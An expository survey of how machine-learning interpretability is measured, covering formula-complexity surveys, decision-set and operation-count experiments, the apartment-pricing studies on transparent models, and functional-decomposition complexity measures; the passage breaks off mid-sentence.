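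It isn't obvious whether a node or a connection is more work for the reader. At a node, they compare one value with a threshold and choose a branch. At a connection, they multiply two numbers and add the result to a total that they have to remember. The connection seems harder, though in the majority network every weight is 1 or −1, so the reader only adds or subtracts.

### How much parts can differ

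Even the parts of a single formula differ a lot in difficulty. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, surveyed 334 people, whom they found through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs or for the right graph, and others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays bounded. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result, as a percentage:

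score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × compositions.

Size is the number of variables, constants and operations. The non-arithmetic operations are powers, roots, sines and cosines, and a composition is one of these applied directly to another. Adding "+ x" to a formula introduces two symbols and lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of the formula introduces only one symbol but lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the formula was already a cosine. A plain count of symbols would wrongly penalize adding "+ x" more than taking the sine.

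The fit is rough, explaining about half of the variation among 73 groups of formulas, and many respondents were probably more comfortable with mathematics than most users of a model. Still, Virgolin and colleagues estimated the exchange rates from people's answers, as a cross-class count would need to do. An exchange rate between nodes and connections would require a similar survey that includes both trees and networks.

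### A comparison that left interpretability out

Unlike Jo and colleagues, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* did not rank methods by interpretability. It compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 with a numerical output and 79 with a yes/no output, and ranked them by accuracy, robustness and training time. The researchers reasoned that comprehensibility often depends on subjective human judgement, that people don't agree on how to measure it, and that such judgements are hard to standardize across very different models. They also considered any count of structure to be specific to one architecture.

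They therefore compared counts only between models of the same family. For linear models, they counted the weights that differed from zero by at least one millionth. Lasso, which penalizes large weights during training, kept far fewer weights than ordinary linear regression and was about as accurate. For trees, they counted nodes. GOSDT, which searches for provably optimal sparse trees, produced much smaller and slightly less accurate trees than the standard method, and took about 100 times as long to train.

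Comparing models only within a family reduces the problem of differing units but doesn't remove it. The linear family included polynomial regression, whose terms can be squares or products of inputs. The researchers noted that the form of these terms, as well as their number, makes a model less transparent, so a model with ten plain weights is easier to read than one with ten polynomial terms.

Their caution also has a drawback. On the datasets with numerical outputs, the strongest methods were explainable boosting machines, which are a type of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. A direct comparison found no significant difference in their accuracy. Someone choosing between them would want to know whether a page of curves or a formula is easier to understand, and the study doesn't help with that. I would still rather have no number than a misleading one, but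 decision complexity is meant to answer a real question.

### Experiments on decision sets

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They used decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. The rules were about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For example, an alien might want dairy or vegetables when it is calm, or when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Half of the experiments were about the aliens' meals and half about their medicines.

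Participants did three tasks with the rules in front of them. They chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one that the experimenters supplied, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. Separate experiments varied three kinds of complexity:

- length, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output
- intermediate concepts, with 1, 3 or 5 combinations of inputs that recur in the rules, either written out each time or defined once under a name
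- repetition, with the relevant inputs appearing 2, 3, 4 or 5 times

The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each combination of topic and kind of complexity. They kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and spent no more than five minutes on any question. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
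|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more output term per rule | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Each extra concept therefore added as much time as five or six extra lines. Both effects of concepts were significant for both topics, and repetition had no significant effect for either. The evidence on length is weaker. After correction for the number of tests, the p-values support an effect only for medicines, although the paper's text reports one only for meals. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

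Lage and colleagues had expected names to help because they shorten the rules. The longer report on the study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), shows that each named concept took up its own line in addition to the four rules. With an average of three concepts, the extra lines would add three or four seconds at the rates in the table, which would account for less than half of the delay. The definitions may also have made the rules harder to scan.

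The same report shows that participants had to work out every concept to reach the answer but could skip any line that didn't apply. Some of the six seconds may therefore reflect extra reasoning steps rather than the burden of a new concept. The study also used only one decision set for each condition, so a peculiarity of one set could affect the results.

The names may matter too. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which used similar rules, an alien counts as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news. The word doesn't help a reader remember the definition. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recognizable concepts sometimes made people faster, and they suggest testing whether familiar or frequently used names would do the same here.

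### Shorter models that are no easier to read

Defining a new term is the easiest way to shorten a model and so game its score. Suppose a designer gives the majority problem an extra input, m, which equals 1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. The tree now needs only one test and two leaves, so its decision complexity falls from 11 to 3. A linear model that outputs m scores 1. Neither model is easier to understand, because the reader still has to understand m, and its definition is the entire original model.

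Designers can do this without meaning to mislead anyone. Jo and colleagues tested a method that reduces the correlation between the data and a protected attribute, such as race, before training. The method applies a learned linear transformation to the features, and the classifier uses the transformed values. Their counting rule leaves out the transformation, although a reader starting from the original record would have to compute it. The same omission occurs whenever the inputs come from heavy feature engineering or from another network.

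Complexity can also move into the nodes. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of several features at each node instead of a single feature. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that such trees can capture complex relationships with fewer nodes, but that their rules can be harder to interpret, especially when many features have non-zero weights. The majority vote needs just one oblique node, with the test x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, which is easier for most readers to understand than a tree of single-feature tests. But a tree whose one node combines 20 features with untidy weights would have the same node count.

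Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, give each node a curve over one feature. Training divides the feature's range into intervals with a small inner tree and assigns each interval to the left or right branch. In their toy example, an ordinary tree needs six splits and the new tree needs two. They also prove that the saving has no upper limit. If the correct output alternates between 0 and 1 along a single feature, an ordinary tree needs another split for every change, while a single curve can cover them all. The curves still contain the thresholds, but the node count no longer includes them.

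The lower node count may reflect a real simplification. An ordinary tree may test the same feature at several levels, and a reader then has to piece together its overall effect, which a plot would show at a glance. Across 26 datasets, the new two-way trees were also slightly more accurate than standard ones (86.3% against 85.2%). But Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that a curve can take more effort to read than a threshold, and they leave experiments on people to future work. Until someone runs them, the lower node count is not evidence that the trees are easier to understand.

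A model can also become shorter by leaving out what the reader wanted to know. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees that approximate networks trained to classify mushrooms. One tests only whether the mushroom has no odour, while the other takes 6.1 tests on average and shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction. The paper argues for the longer tree because the short one reveals little about the model as a whole. But if a network relied on odour alone, the short tree would describe it completely, so the objection depends on how faithful the tree is to the network.

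Counting every definition down to the original inputs would guard against hidden complexity, but it would also penalize terms that help the reader. The count for the tree that uses m would include the majority vote inside m, and the count for a curve would include each of its thresholds. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of "neurological disorder", which stands for a collection of diseases. A doctor can use the term without going through the list, while a patient might need the list to follow the model. How much a definition should add to the count therefore depends on the reader, and a vendor who is free to choose the reader can choose one who already knows all the vendor's terms.

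## Counting calculation steps, and a test of the count on 1,000 people

A count of a tree's parts includes nodes that play no role in a given prediction. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 workshop paper by Slack, Friedler and colleagues, instead uses the runtime operation count, which is the number of operations a program performs when it runs the model on one input. This measure seems to avoid the problem of comparing nodes with weights, because a program for any model class consists of operations such as additions and comparisons. The researchers also tested the count on 1,000 people, each of whom worked through a tree, a logistic model and a neural network.

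### The counting rule

The researchers rewrote the prediction code of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, in plain Python and traced each run to count its operations. They separated arithmetic operations from boolean ones, which give a true or false result, and counted reading a value from memory as arithmetic.

A longer report of the same title, by Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), gives the counts for two inputs to one tree. An input that reaches a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations, 6 arithmetic and 11 boolean. An input that reaches a leaf at depth 10 takes 32, 11 arithmetic and 21 boolean. At each branching node, the program reads a value, checks whether the node is a leaf, and performs the test. These three operations per node account for 15 and 30 of the totals. The remaining two are presumably one more read and one more leaf check at the end of the path. A path of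 depth d therefore takes

operations = 3d + 2,

of which d + 1 are arithmetic and 2d + 1 are boolean. This reproduces both reported counts exactly.

The majority tree takes 8 operations when the first two inputs match and 11 when they differ, an average of 9.5. The table also includes counts for the linear rule and the network, made by hand in a similar way. These counts treat each read, addition, subtraction, comparison and relu as one operation and leave out multiplication by 1.

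| Program for the majority vote | Reads and leaf checks | Other operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, two tests | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Tree, three tests | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Linear rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Network, each hidden unit adds up the inputs | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Network, inputs added up once and the sum reused | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The linear rule has the lowest total, but most of the tree's operations are bookkeeping. A person looking at a diagram can see which nodes are leaves, and without the bookkeeping the tree's total is no higher than the rule's. The network's score falls by a third if the programmer reuses the sum, which makes it lower than the score for the tree's longer path. So the count still depends on conventions, now those of the programmer.

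Running time has the same weakness. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it as one proxy for interpretability, alongside a user study. Trees with 64 test nodes took an average of 236 microseconds in scikit-learn and 79 as plain Python programs, while neural networks took 466. Converting a tree to a program may help a reader who knows Python, but the threefold difference in speed comes from the software and doesn't measure whether the tree is easier to understand.

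### How the experiment worked

Slack and colleagues used synthetic data so that participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. They trained one model of each class on each of four datasets. For each dataset, they drew 10,000 random points and labelled them by whether one coordinate was negative. In three of the datasets, they then rotated the points so that the label depended on every input. All the models were at least 99% accurate on new data.

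If anything, these datasets suit logistic models, which separate the two labels with a straight line or a flat plane, as the true rule does. A tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate a slanted line with a staircase, which can take many tests, although one test is enough in the dataset without rotation.

Participants came from Prolific and had at least a high school education. Each participant saw the three model classes in random order, with a different dataset for each class. To test simulatability, the researchers first asked them to work out a model's output for a given input. The researchers then changed one value slightly and asked for the new output, which they called a "what if" question. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the change reversed the output half the time, so neither guessing nor repeating the first answer would be right more than half the time.

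Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the logistic model, they filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results and a constant, and applied the logistic function to the total. The worksheet suggested using Google for this last step. For the network, they filled in a similar worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer. For the "what if" questions on these two classes, participants could see their earlier calculations but got no new worksheet.

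The researchers kept the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had answered to the best of their ability. They had registered two hypotheses in advance, that as the operation count rises, fewer people should answer correctly and those who do should take longer. The comparison between model classes was not among them. Because the researchers considered 28 statistical tests, they multiplied every p-value by 28, a strict correction that can produce values above 1.

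### Trees came out ahead

The table shows how many of the 930 people answered correctly.

| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better with trees than with either of the other classes on every task, and chance doesn't plausibly explain the differences. They also did better with logistic regression than with the network on the "what if" questions (corrected p = 0.003) and on both tasks together (p = 0.0006), but the study didn't show that logistic regression was easier to simulate. The corrected p-value for simulation was 1.3, or about 0.046 before correction. Slack and colleagues suggest that the two worksheets were too similar to produce a difference.

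They conclude that trees and logistic models are locally interpretable and neural networks are not, because people beat chance on both tasks with the first two but not on the network's "what if" questions (p = 0.78). But a model class can pass this test even if most people can't work out the answer. Assuming everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, 27% of people worked out the logistic model's output, compared with 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. Fewer than half got both logistic questions right, even though participants had a worksheet and the model fitted the data almost perfectly.

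The size of the networks is also unclear. The text of both reports describes one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet printed in the longer report has two such layers (f, g and h, then j, k and l). With two inputs, as in the worksheet, a network with one hidden layer needs 9 multiplications, while the printed one needs 18. The number of inputs is uncertain too. The longer report describes datasets with two, four and eight inputs, but its printed logistic worksheet has five. The operation counts depend on the number of layers and inputs, so someone repeating the study would need to check the released code and survey.

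### What the count predicted

On every task, people took longer when the operation count was higher, as the researchers had expected. For the worksheets this was almost guaranteed, because people had to carry out the operations one by one. Accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees. Logistic models and networks showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts covered a smaller range or because the count matters less for them.

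The kind of mistake people make may also matter, because a wrong turn in a tree leads to a different leaf, while an arithmetic slip often leaves the answer unchanged. In the printed network example, a is −85, b is −17, and the total for unit k is about −221. Relu turns any negative total into 0, so the unit's output would still be 0 if the reader's total were wrong by 200.

In the same example, a reader who understands the calculation can answer the "what if" question without redoing the worksheet. All three units in the second layer output 0, so the answer "no" comes entirely from the final constant, −4.78. Unit j has only zero weights, and the totals for k and l are far below zero, so a small change in a can't alter the answer. The shortcut for a logistic model is even simpler, because changing one input changes only one product. Yet Slack and colleagues compared the "what if" answers for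 both model classes with the number of operations in a full run.

Operations can also be easy to perform but hard to interpret. Some models add up the scores of all the rules that apply to a case. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) links the work of tracing a prediction in such a model to the number of rules that apply at once, a measure similar to an operation count. But it notes that rules about the same features can apply together with opposite signs, so neither can be read as the model's conclusion. A reader can easily add scores of 3 and −2, but the sum doesn't explain why the model has both rules.

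There is independent evidence that path length matters for trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 data-mining researchers, university staff and students questions about small trees that classified animals. When people classified an animal, they took significantly longer with a deeper path in 13 of 18 comparisons. Depth had no effect on accuracy, probably because the task was so easy that people got 98% of the answers right.

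Path length was less useful for judging whole trees. When participants rated the difficulty of 11 trees, their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.74 with the summed depth of the leaves. This fits Lipton's suggestion that following one prediction and understanding the whole model are different kinds of simulatability. An operation count addresses only the ability to follow one prediction.

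### Class, size and display changed together

People may have done worst with neural networks because networks are inherently harder, because these networks needed more operations, or because the worksheets ran over several pages. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The operation counts of the logistic models and the networks didn't overlap, so there were no models with similar counts to compare. Friedler and colleagues report that people had trouble above about 100 operations, but say further work is needed to establish whether the operations or the networks themselves caused the trouble. By the formula above, a tree path would need 33 tests to exceed 100 operations.

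The display also differed by model class. Only the tree had a diagram, and the logistic worksheet made its model harder to work through than necessary. Its last step was to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. This is true exactly when the total is at least 0, so participants could have checked the sign of the total instead and skipped several operations. Friedler and colleagues deliberately kept the displays close to the raw calculation, and they caution that their results apply to the models together with these displays.

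*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* found that participants were much better at estimating the size of a change in the output when the model was linearised, but only slightly better at predicting its direction. Slack and colleagues asked only for a yes or no answer, so the logistic function may have hindered their participants more by adding arithmetic than by obscuring how the model behaved.

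Other experiments confirm that display matters even within one model class. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of a tree on a scale from −3 to 3. The average preference was 2.31 for a diagram over plain text, compared with 1.92 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10. These ratings are opinions, but *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) also measured performance. People were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with trees or two kinds of rules.

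The advantage of trees probably isn't all due to the diagram, though. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people worked with a neural network and a tree-based controller, which was shown as a diagram or as a paragraph of text. They simulated the tree more accurately than the network, and faster in either format. Results were similar for the diagram and the text. The diagram therefore can't be the whole explanation in that study, but the network may still have required more calculation.

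A better test of the operation count would include logistic models and networks with the same number of operations, and trees in worksheet form ("if a is below 12, go to line 4"). If people still did best with trees, the model class itself would be a more likely cause of the difference.

### Lowering the count without making the model clearer

The easiest way to cut operations is to store the answers. A program can keep the eight outputs of the majority vote in a list and use the three inputs as the address, so that a single read gives the answer. With 20 yes/no inputs, the list has 1,048,576 entries and the program still needs only one read. A person with that list could simulate any prediction but would learn almost nothing about the function as a whole. The eight-row table is a good display of its function, but storing answers becomes gaming when the table is too long to read.

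Engineers already make this kind of change for efficiency. *Deep Lookup Network* (2025) replaces the multiplications in neural network layers with table lookups and, after training, folds the remaining scaling factors into the tables. A score that counted only multiplications would fall to zero for these layers, although the network would be no easier to understand. Slack and colleagues' rule is harder to game this way because it counts each table read as an operation.

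The count can be gamed with precomputed features. Adding the input m, which already contains the majority vote, lowers the tree's count from 8 or 11 to 5. A milder version of this trick may not help readers either. Piltaver and colleagues made trees shallower by combining pairs of yes/no attributes, such as whether an animal is aquatic and whether it breathes, into single attributes with three values. When participants compared such a tree with its binary version, 42% saw little or no difference, and the rest split evenly over which was clearer.

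A designer can also exploit how the count varies between inputs. Suppose a tree settles 95% of cases with one test and the rest with 30. The common cases take 5 operations and the rare ones 92, so the average is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 92 = 9.35. That is slightly below the average for the majority tree, which has only five branching nodes. If the rare cases are patients with unusual symptoms, the average hides the part of the model that a doctor most needs to check. But short paths for common cases are legitimate in themselves, and Piltaver and colleagues recommend them.

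Researchers have already used averages of this kind as training targets. *Beyond Sparsity* penalizes a neural network during training if the tree that imitates it has long paths on average. The training method requires a penalty that changes smoothly with the network's weights, and path length doesn't, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it. They kept refitting the second network as the weights changed, because examples from early in training became less relevant. Otherwise, training could have lowered the estimate while the true path length stayed the same.

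Even for a single path, a high count may reflect unnecessary tests in the tree rather than a difficult decision. The majority tree takes 11 operations on the input 0, 1, 1, although the last two values determine the majority and make the test of x₁ unnecessary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a logically sufficient explanation of its output.

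The opposite error can occur with the method in *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020), which runs several small trees in sequence and stops at the first one that gives a positive answer. The user sees only the path through that last tree, which makes explanations of positive answers over 40% shorter than with an ordinary tree. But reproducing the decision also requires going through the earlier trees, so a complete operation count would include them. Reporting the longest path alongside the average would reveal the 30-test branch in the earlier example.

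## Whether a transparent model helps people make better decisions

Friedler and colleagues asked people to work out what a model would output, but people who use a model to make decisions at work usually need to know when to rely on it and when to overrule it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether people also make good use of a model they can simulate. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

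### One set of predictions, four displays

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. Most participants also had the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

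The other version used all eight features but kept the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. Each version explained 82% of the variation in prices. The two gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the test apartments.

Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only which features went into a box labelled "model". There were four displays in all, and a fifth group had no model. The predictions were the same across the displays, so differences in behaviour between those groups had to come from the display. In Bell and colleagues' study, by contrast, the forests and the simpler models could give different predictions.

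The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They practised on ten apartments, for which they learned the actual prices. They then went through three steps for each of twelve new apartments:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw what it did predict.
3. They gave their own estimate of the selling price.

Simulation error is the distance between a person's guess of the model's prediction and the actual prediction. The distance between that prediction and the person's own estimate of the apartment's price shows how closely they followed the model. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which led the model to overprice them.

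### Simulating and following the model

People simulated the model most accurately when it had two features and visible weights (p < 0.001). The table shows how much larger the average simulation error was with the other displays. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report the largest gap, and the two approximate figures are calculated from their test statistics.

| Display | Extra simulation error |
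|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | – |
| Two features, weights hidden | about $74,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | about $108,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $129,000 |

Showing people the model's weights helped a lot when there were two. When there were eight, people did slightly worse with the weights than without them, although the difference was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.04). Everyone had gained some sense of the model's prices from practice, and people shown eight weights may have tried to do the arithmetic and got it wrong.

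The researchers had also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but they found no significant difference on the ordinary apartments (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates on average, because people with a model made better estimates than people without one but worse estimates than the model itself. The average errors of the four groups differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price. Being much better at simulating the model therefore had almost no effect on the quality of people's decisions.

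A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave very similar results. The third, with 999 people, used a different measure of following. Participants estimated every price before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. The weight they gave to the model's advice is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and moves to $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, the visible two-feature model had no significant advantage over the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.205).

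These tests compare only two of the four displays. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also published statistics comparing the two displays that showed the model's weights with the two that hid them. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights made predictions slightly further from the model's on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). In the third, they relied more on its advice (p = 0.001). Neither comparison was among the preregistered hypotheses. Showing the weights may affect how closely people follow a model, but the direction isn't consistent.

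### Missing a large mistake

The last apartment in the test was invented, so it has no true price. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the two-feature formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The apartment before it was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. The $1.5 million prediction was much too high, because a third bathroom in a slightly smaller apartment could hardly add $850,000.

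People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's price (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected them to be better at catching the model's error. The average estimate was $1.48 million when two weights were visible. The second experiment confirmed the result (p < 0.001).

The effect was fairly small. The published statistics imply that the estimates of people who saw the weights were on average about $37,000 closer to the model's price than those of people who didn't, a difference of 2.5% of that price. In the second experiment, the gap was about $6,700 on a price of $150,000. Both gaps are small compared with the model's likely error.

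The evidence from the real apartment is harder to interpret. In the first experiment, showing people the model's weights did not significantly affect how far their estimates were from its prediction (p = 0.24), yet people who saw the weights made larger errors about the actual price (p < 0.001). If an estimate lies between the actual price and the model's prediction, moving it closer to one moves it equally far from the other. Both results can therefore hold only if many estimates lay outside that range. The evidence that the model itself did harm here is clearer, since people without one made the best estimates.

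Simulating a model and catching its mistakes require different knowledge. For example, a reader who sees three doctors' votes on a diagnosis can predict the majority verdict without knowing when it is wrong. Knowing a model's rule may even make its mistakes harder to see. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the visible two-feature model on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's. They had probably learned the rule that a bathroom is worth $350,000, which is useful for an ordinary apartment but misleading for one with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

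A score based on simulatability alone would rank the visible two-feature model first. Yet people who used it made no better decisions about ordinary apartments, and seeing the weights made them worse at correcting the model's prediction for the invented apartment. A designer who optimizes such a score would have no reason to notice this. To test whether a display helps people catch errors, a study has to include cases that the model gets badly wrong and measure how far people correct its predictions.

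Visible weights did help the researchers, who saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design the invented apartment. Transparency may be much more valuable for looking for flaws in a model before anyone uses it than for judging one apartment after another with its help.

### Information overload and a warning message

In the third experiment, visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting the invented apartment's price (p = 0.847). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is information overload, where a display full of numbers distracts people from the apartment's odd layout. Participants in the third experiment had already studied every apartment before the model appeared.

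The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People who could simulate the model well therefore had a high number in front of them, while people who couldn't see the model's weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

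The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One was the invented apartment from before, and the other had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Half of the participants saw a red message beside these apartments pointing out the combination, with a request to take it into account.

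Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less (p < 0.001 for both apartments). Nobody had guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on a guess can't explain this. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant (p = 0.996 and 0.101).

This fits the overload explanation but doesn't establish it. The message would also help someone who had noticed the third bathroom but trusted the formula's price for it. Overload should also be worst for people who saw eight weights, yet in both of the first two experiments, people who saw two weights gave the average estimate closest to the model's inflated price. On the ordinary apartments, though, people who saw eight weights were worst at simulating the model, followed it least and made the largest errors. The researchers didn't record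 what people looked at or how they reasoned, so they couldn't test the explanation directly.

They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for people's own estimates first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. The warnings in the experiment were always right. In practice, a second model would have to detect the unusual cases, and users might start ignoring its warnings after a few false alarms. A designer could also use warnings to game a test of error detection by writing them for exactly the mistakes the test contained, so the test cases should be withheld from designers.

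### One task, and newer evidence

All four experiments used laypeople, linear models and apartment prices. Participants received a flat payment of between $1 and $2.50, so careless estimates didn't reduce their pay. In every large mistake tested, the model overpriced an apartment because it had extra bathrooms. An estate agent might spot that at once, with or without seeing the weights. As far as participants knew, the hidden model could have been a neural network, but the experiments don't show how people would cope with seeing a network's weights.

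Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and paid a bonus for accuracy. Some participants saw the curves of the GAM helping them, and others weren't shown how it worked. In four of the six groups, people had to choose once between using the model and predicting alone. Of those who saw the curves, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't (p = 0.72). Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose it from 51% to 74%.

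Average errors were 109 bikes with the curves and 116 without them (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect such a small effect reliably, so a modest benefit remains possible. Their results agree with the apartment experiments about following a model, but the researchers didn't test whether people could simulate the model or catch its mistakes.

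Research on a different kind of task supports the finding about mistakes. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes work by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson on computer-aided detection, the kind of software that helps staff look for cancer in mammograms. They found that making the system more transparent impaired people's decisions in visual search.

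*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), by contrast, found a benefit from transparency. In this clinical task, people marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, with help from a transparent or an opaque AI system. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real arousals they marked with the share of their marks that were correct, was on average 18% higher with the transparent system. The benefit depended on when the help came and was largest, at about 30%, when the AI served as quality control, which is compatible with the advice to let people judge first. The advantage was not significant for total counts of arousals, as opposed to individual events.

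The apartment experiments showed people how the model calculated a price, but during the test they did not show its past errors. *Comparables XAI* (2026) had people estimate house prices, salaries or energy use, and some of its explanations listed similar cases with both the AI's predictions and the actual values. One participant noticed that the AI had underestimated the prices of all the similar houses and raised their own estimate accordingly. Another only checked that the direction of the adjustments made sense and then accepted the AI's figure. These are individual remarks, but they suggest that seeing a model's record on similar cases may help some people catch its mistakes in a way that seeing its weights does not.

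## Measuring the learned function and not its written form

Counts of nodes or calculation steps change when a designer rewrites a model, even if every output stays the same. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) avoids this problem by measuring only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Its three measures work for any model class because they don't require access to the model's code or parameters. A decision tree whose single test is "does this neural network output 1?" gets the same scores as the network.

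The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Quantifying Interpretability of Arbitrary Machine Learning Models Through Functional Decomposition* (2019), but the revised version refers to complexity instead. It argues that low scores make explanations produced after training shorter and more reliable, which is a weaker claim than that people can understand the model itself. The stronger claim still appears elsewhere, for example in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), which presents two of the measures as ways to quantify interpretability.

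### Splitting a function into curves and interactions

Functional decomposition splits a model's function f into a constant, one curve for each feature, and a remainder:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + interactions.

The constant f₀ is the average prediction. The curves are called main effects, and the remainder is everything that depends on combinations of features. A GAM without pair terms has no remainder, because it is a sum of curves. Other functions can be divided between curves and remainder in many ways, so Molnar and colleagues use accumulated local effects (ALE), a method from Apley's *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016).

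To draw the ALE curve for floor area in a model of house prices, an analyst would

1. divide the range of floor areas in the data into intervals,
2. take each house in an interval and compute how much the predicted price changes if its floor area goes from the bottom of the interval to the top and nothing else changes,
3. average these differences within each interval, and
4. add up the averages from the smallest floor area upwards, then shift the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

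Since each house stays within its own interval, the method avoids unrealistic cases, such as a studio flat with the floor area of a mansion. Apley tested it on a tree with 100 leaves, fitted to 200 points with two strongly correlated inputs and the output x₁ + x₂². The ALE curves came close to the correct line and parabola, while an older method that relies on unrealistic cases did badly. The two curves are also much easier to understand than a diagram of the tree.

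### The three measures

The number of features (NF) counts the features that affect the predictions. For each feature, the algorithm draws M cases from the data and replaces the feature's value in each with a different value from another case. If any of the M predictions changes, the feature counts as used. A small sample can miss a feature that a tree uses, because changing the feature's value affects the prediction only if the change crosses a threshold. In a test on Boston housing data, the count for trees was off by an average of 0.28 features with M = 10 and 0.02 with M = 50, and it was exact with M = 500.

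Interaction strength (IAS) measures how badly the constant and the curves reproduce the model's predictions:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − … − fₚ(xₚ))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)².

Both sums run over the cases in the data. IAS is 0 if the curves reproduce the model perfectly, and an IAS of 0.25 means they miss a quarter of the variation in its predictions.

Main effect complexity (MEC) measures how complicated the curves are. The algorithm first approximates each curve with a straight line. If the line explains less than 95% of the curve's variance, the algorithm splits it into more and more segments until the fit is good enough or the number of segments reaches a limit. It then makes segments flat wherever the fit allows. A curve with K segments scores

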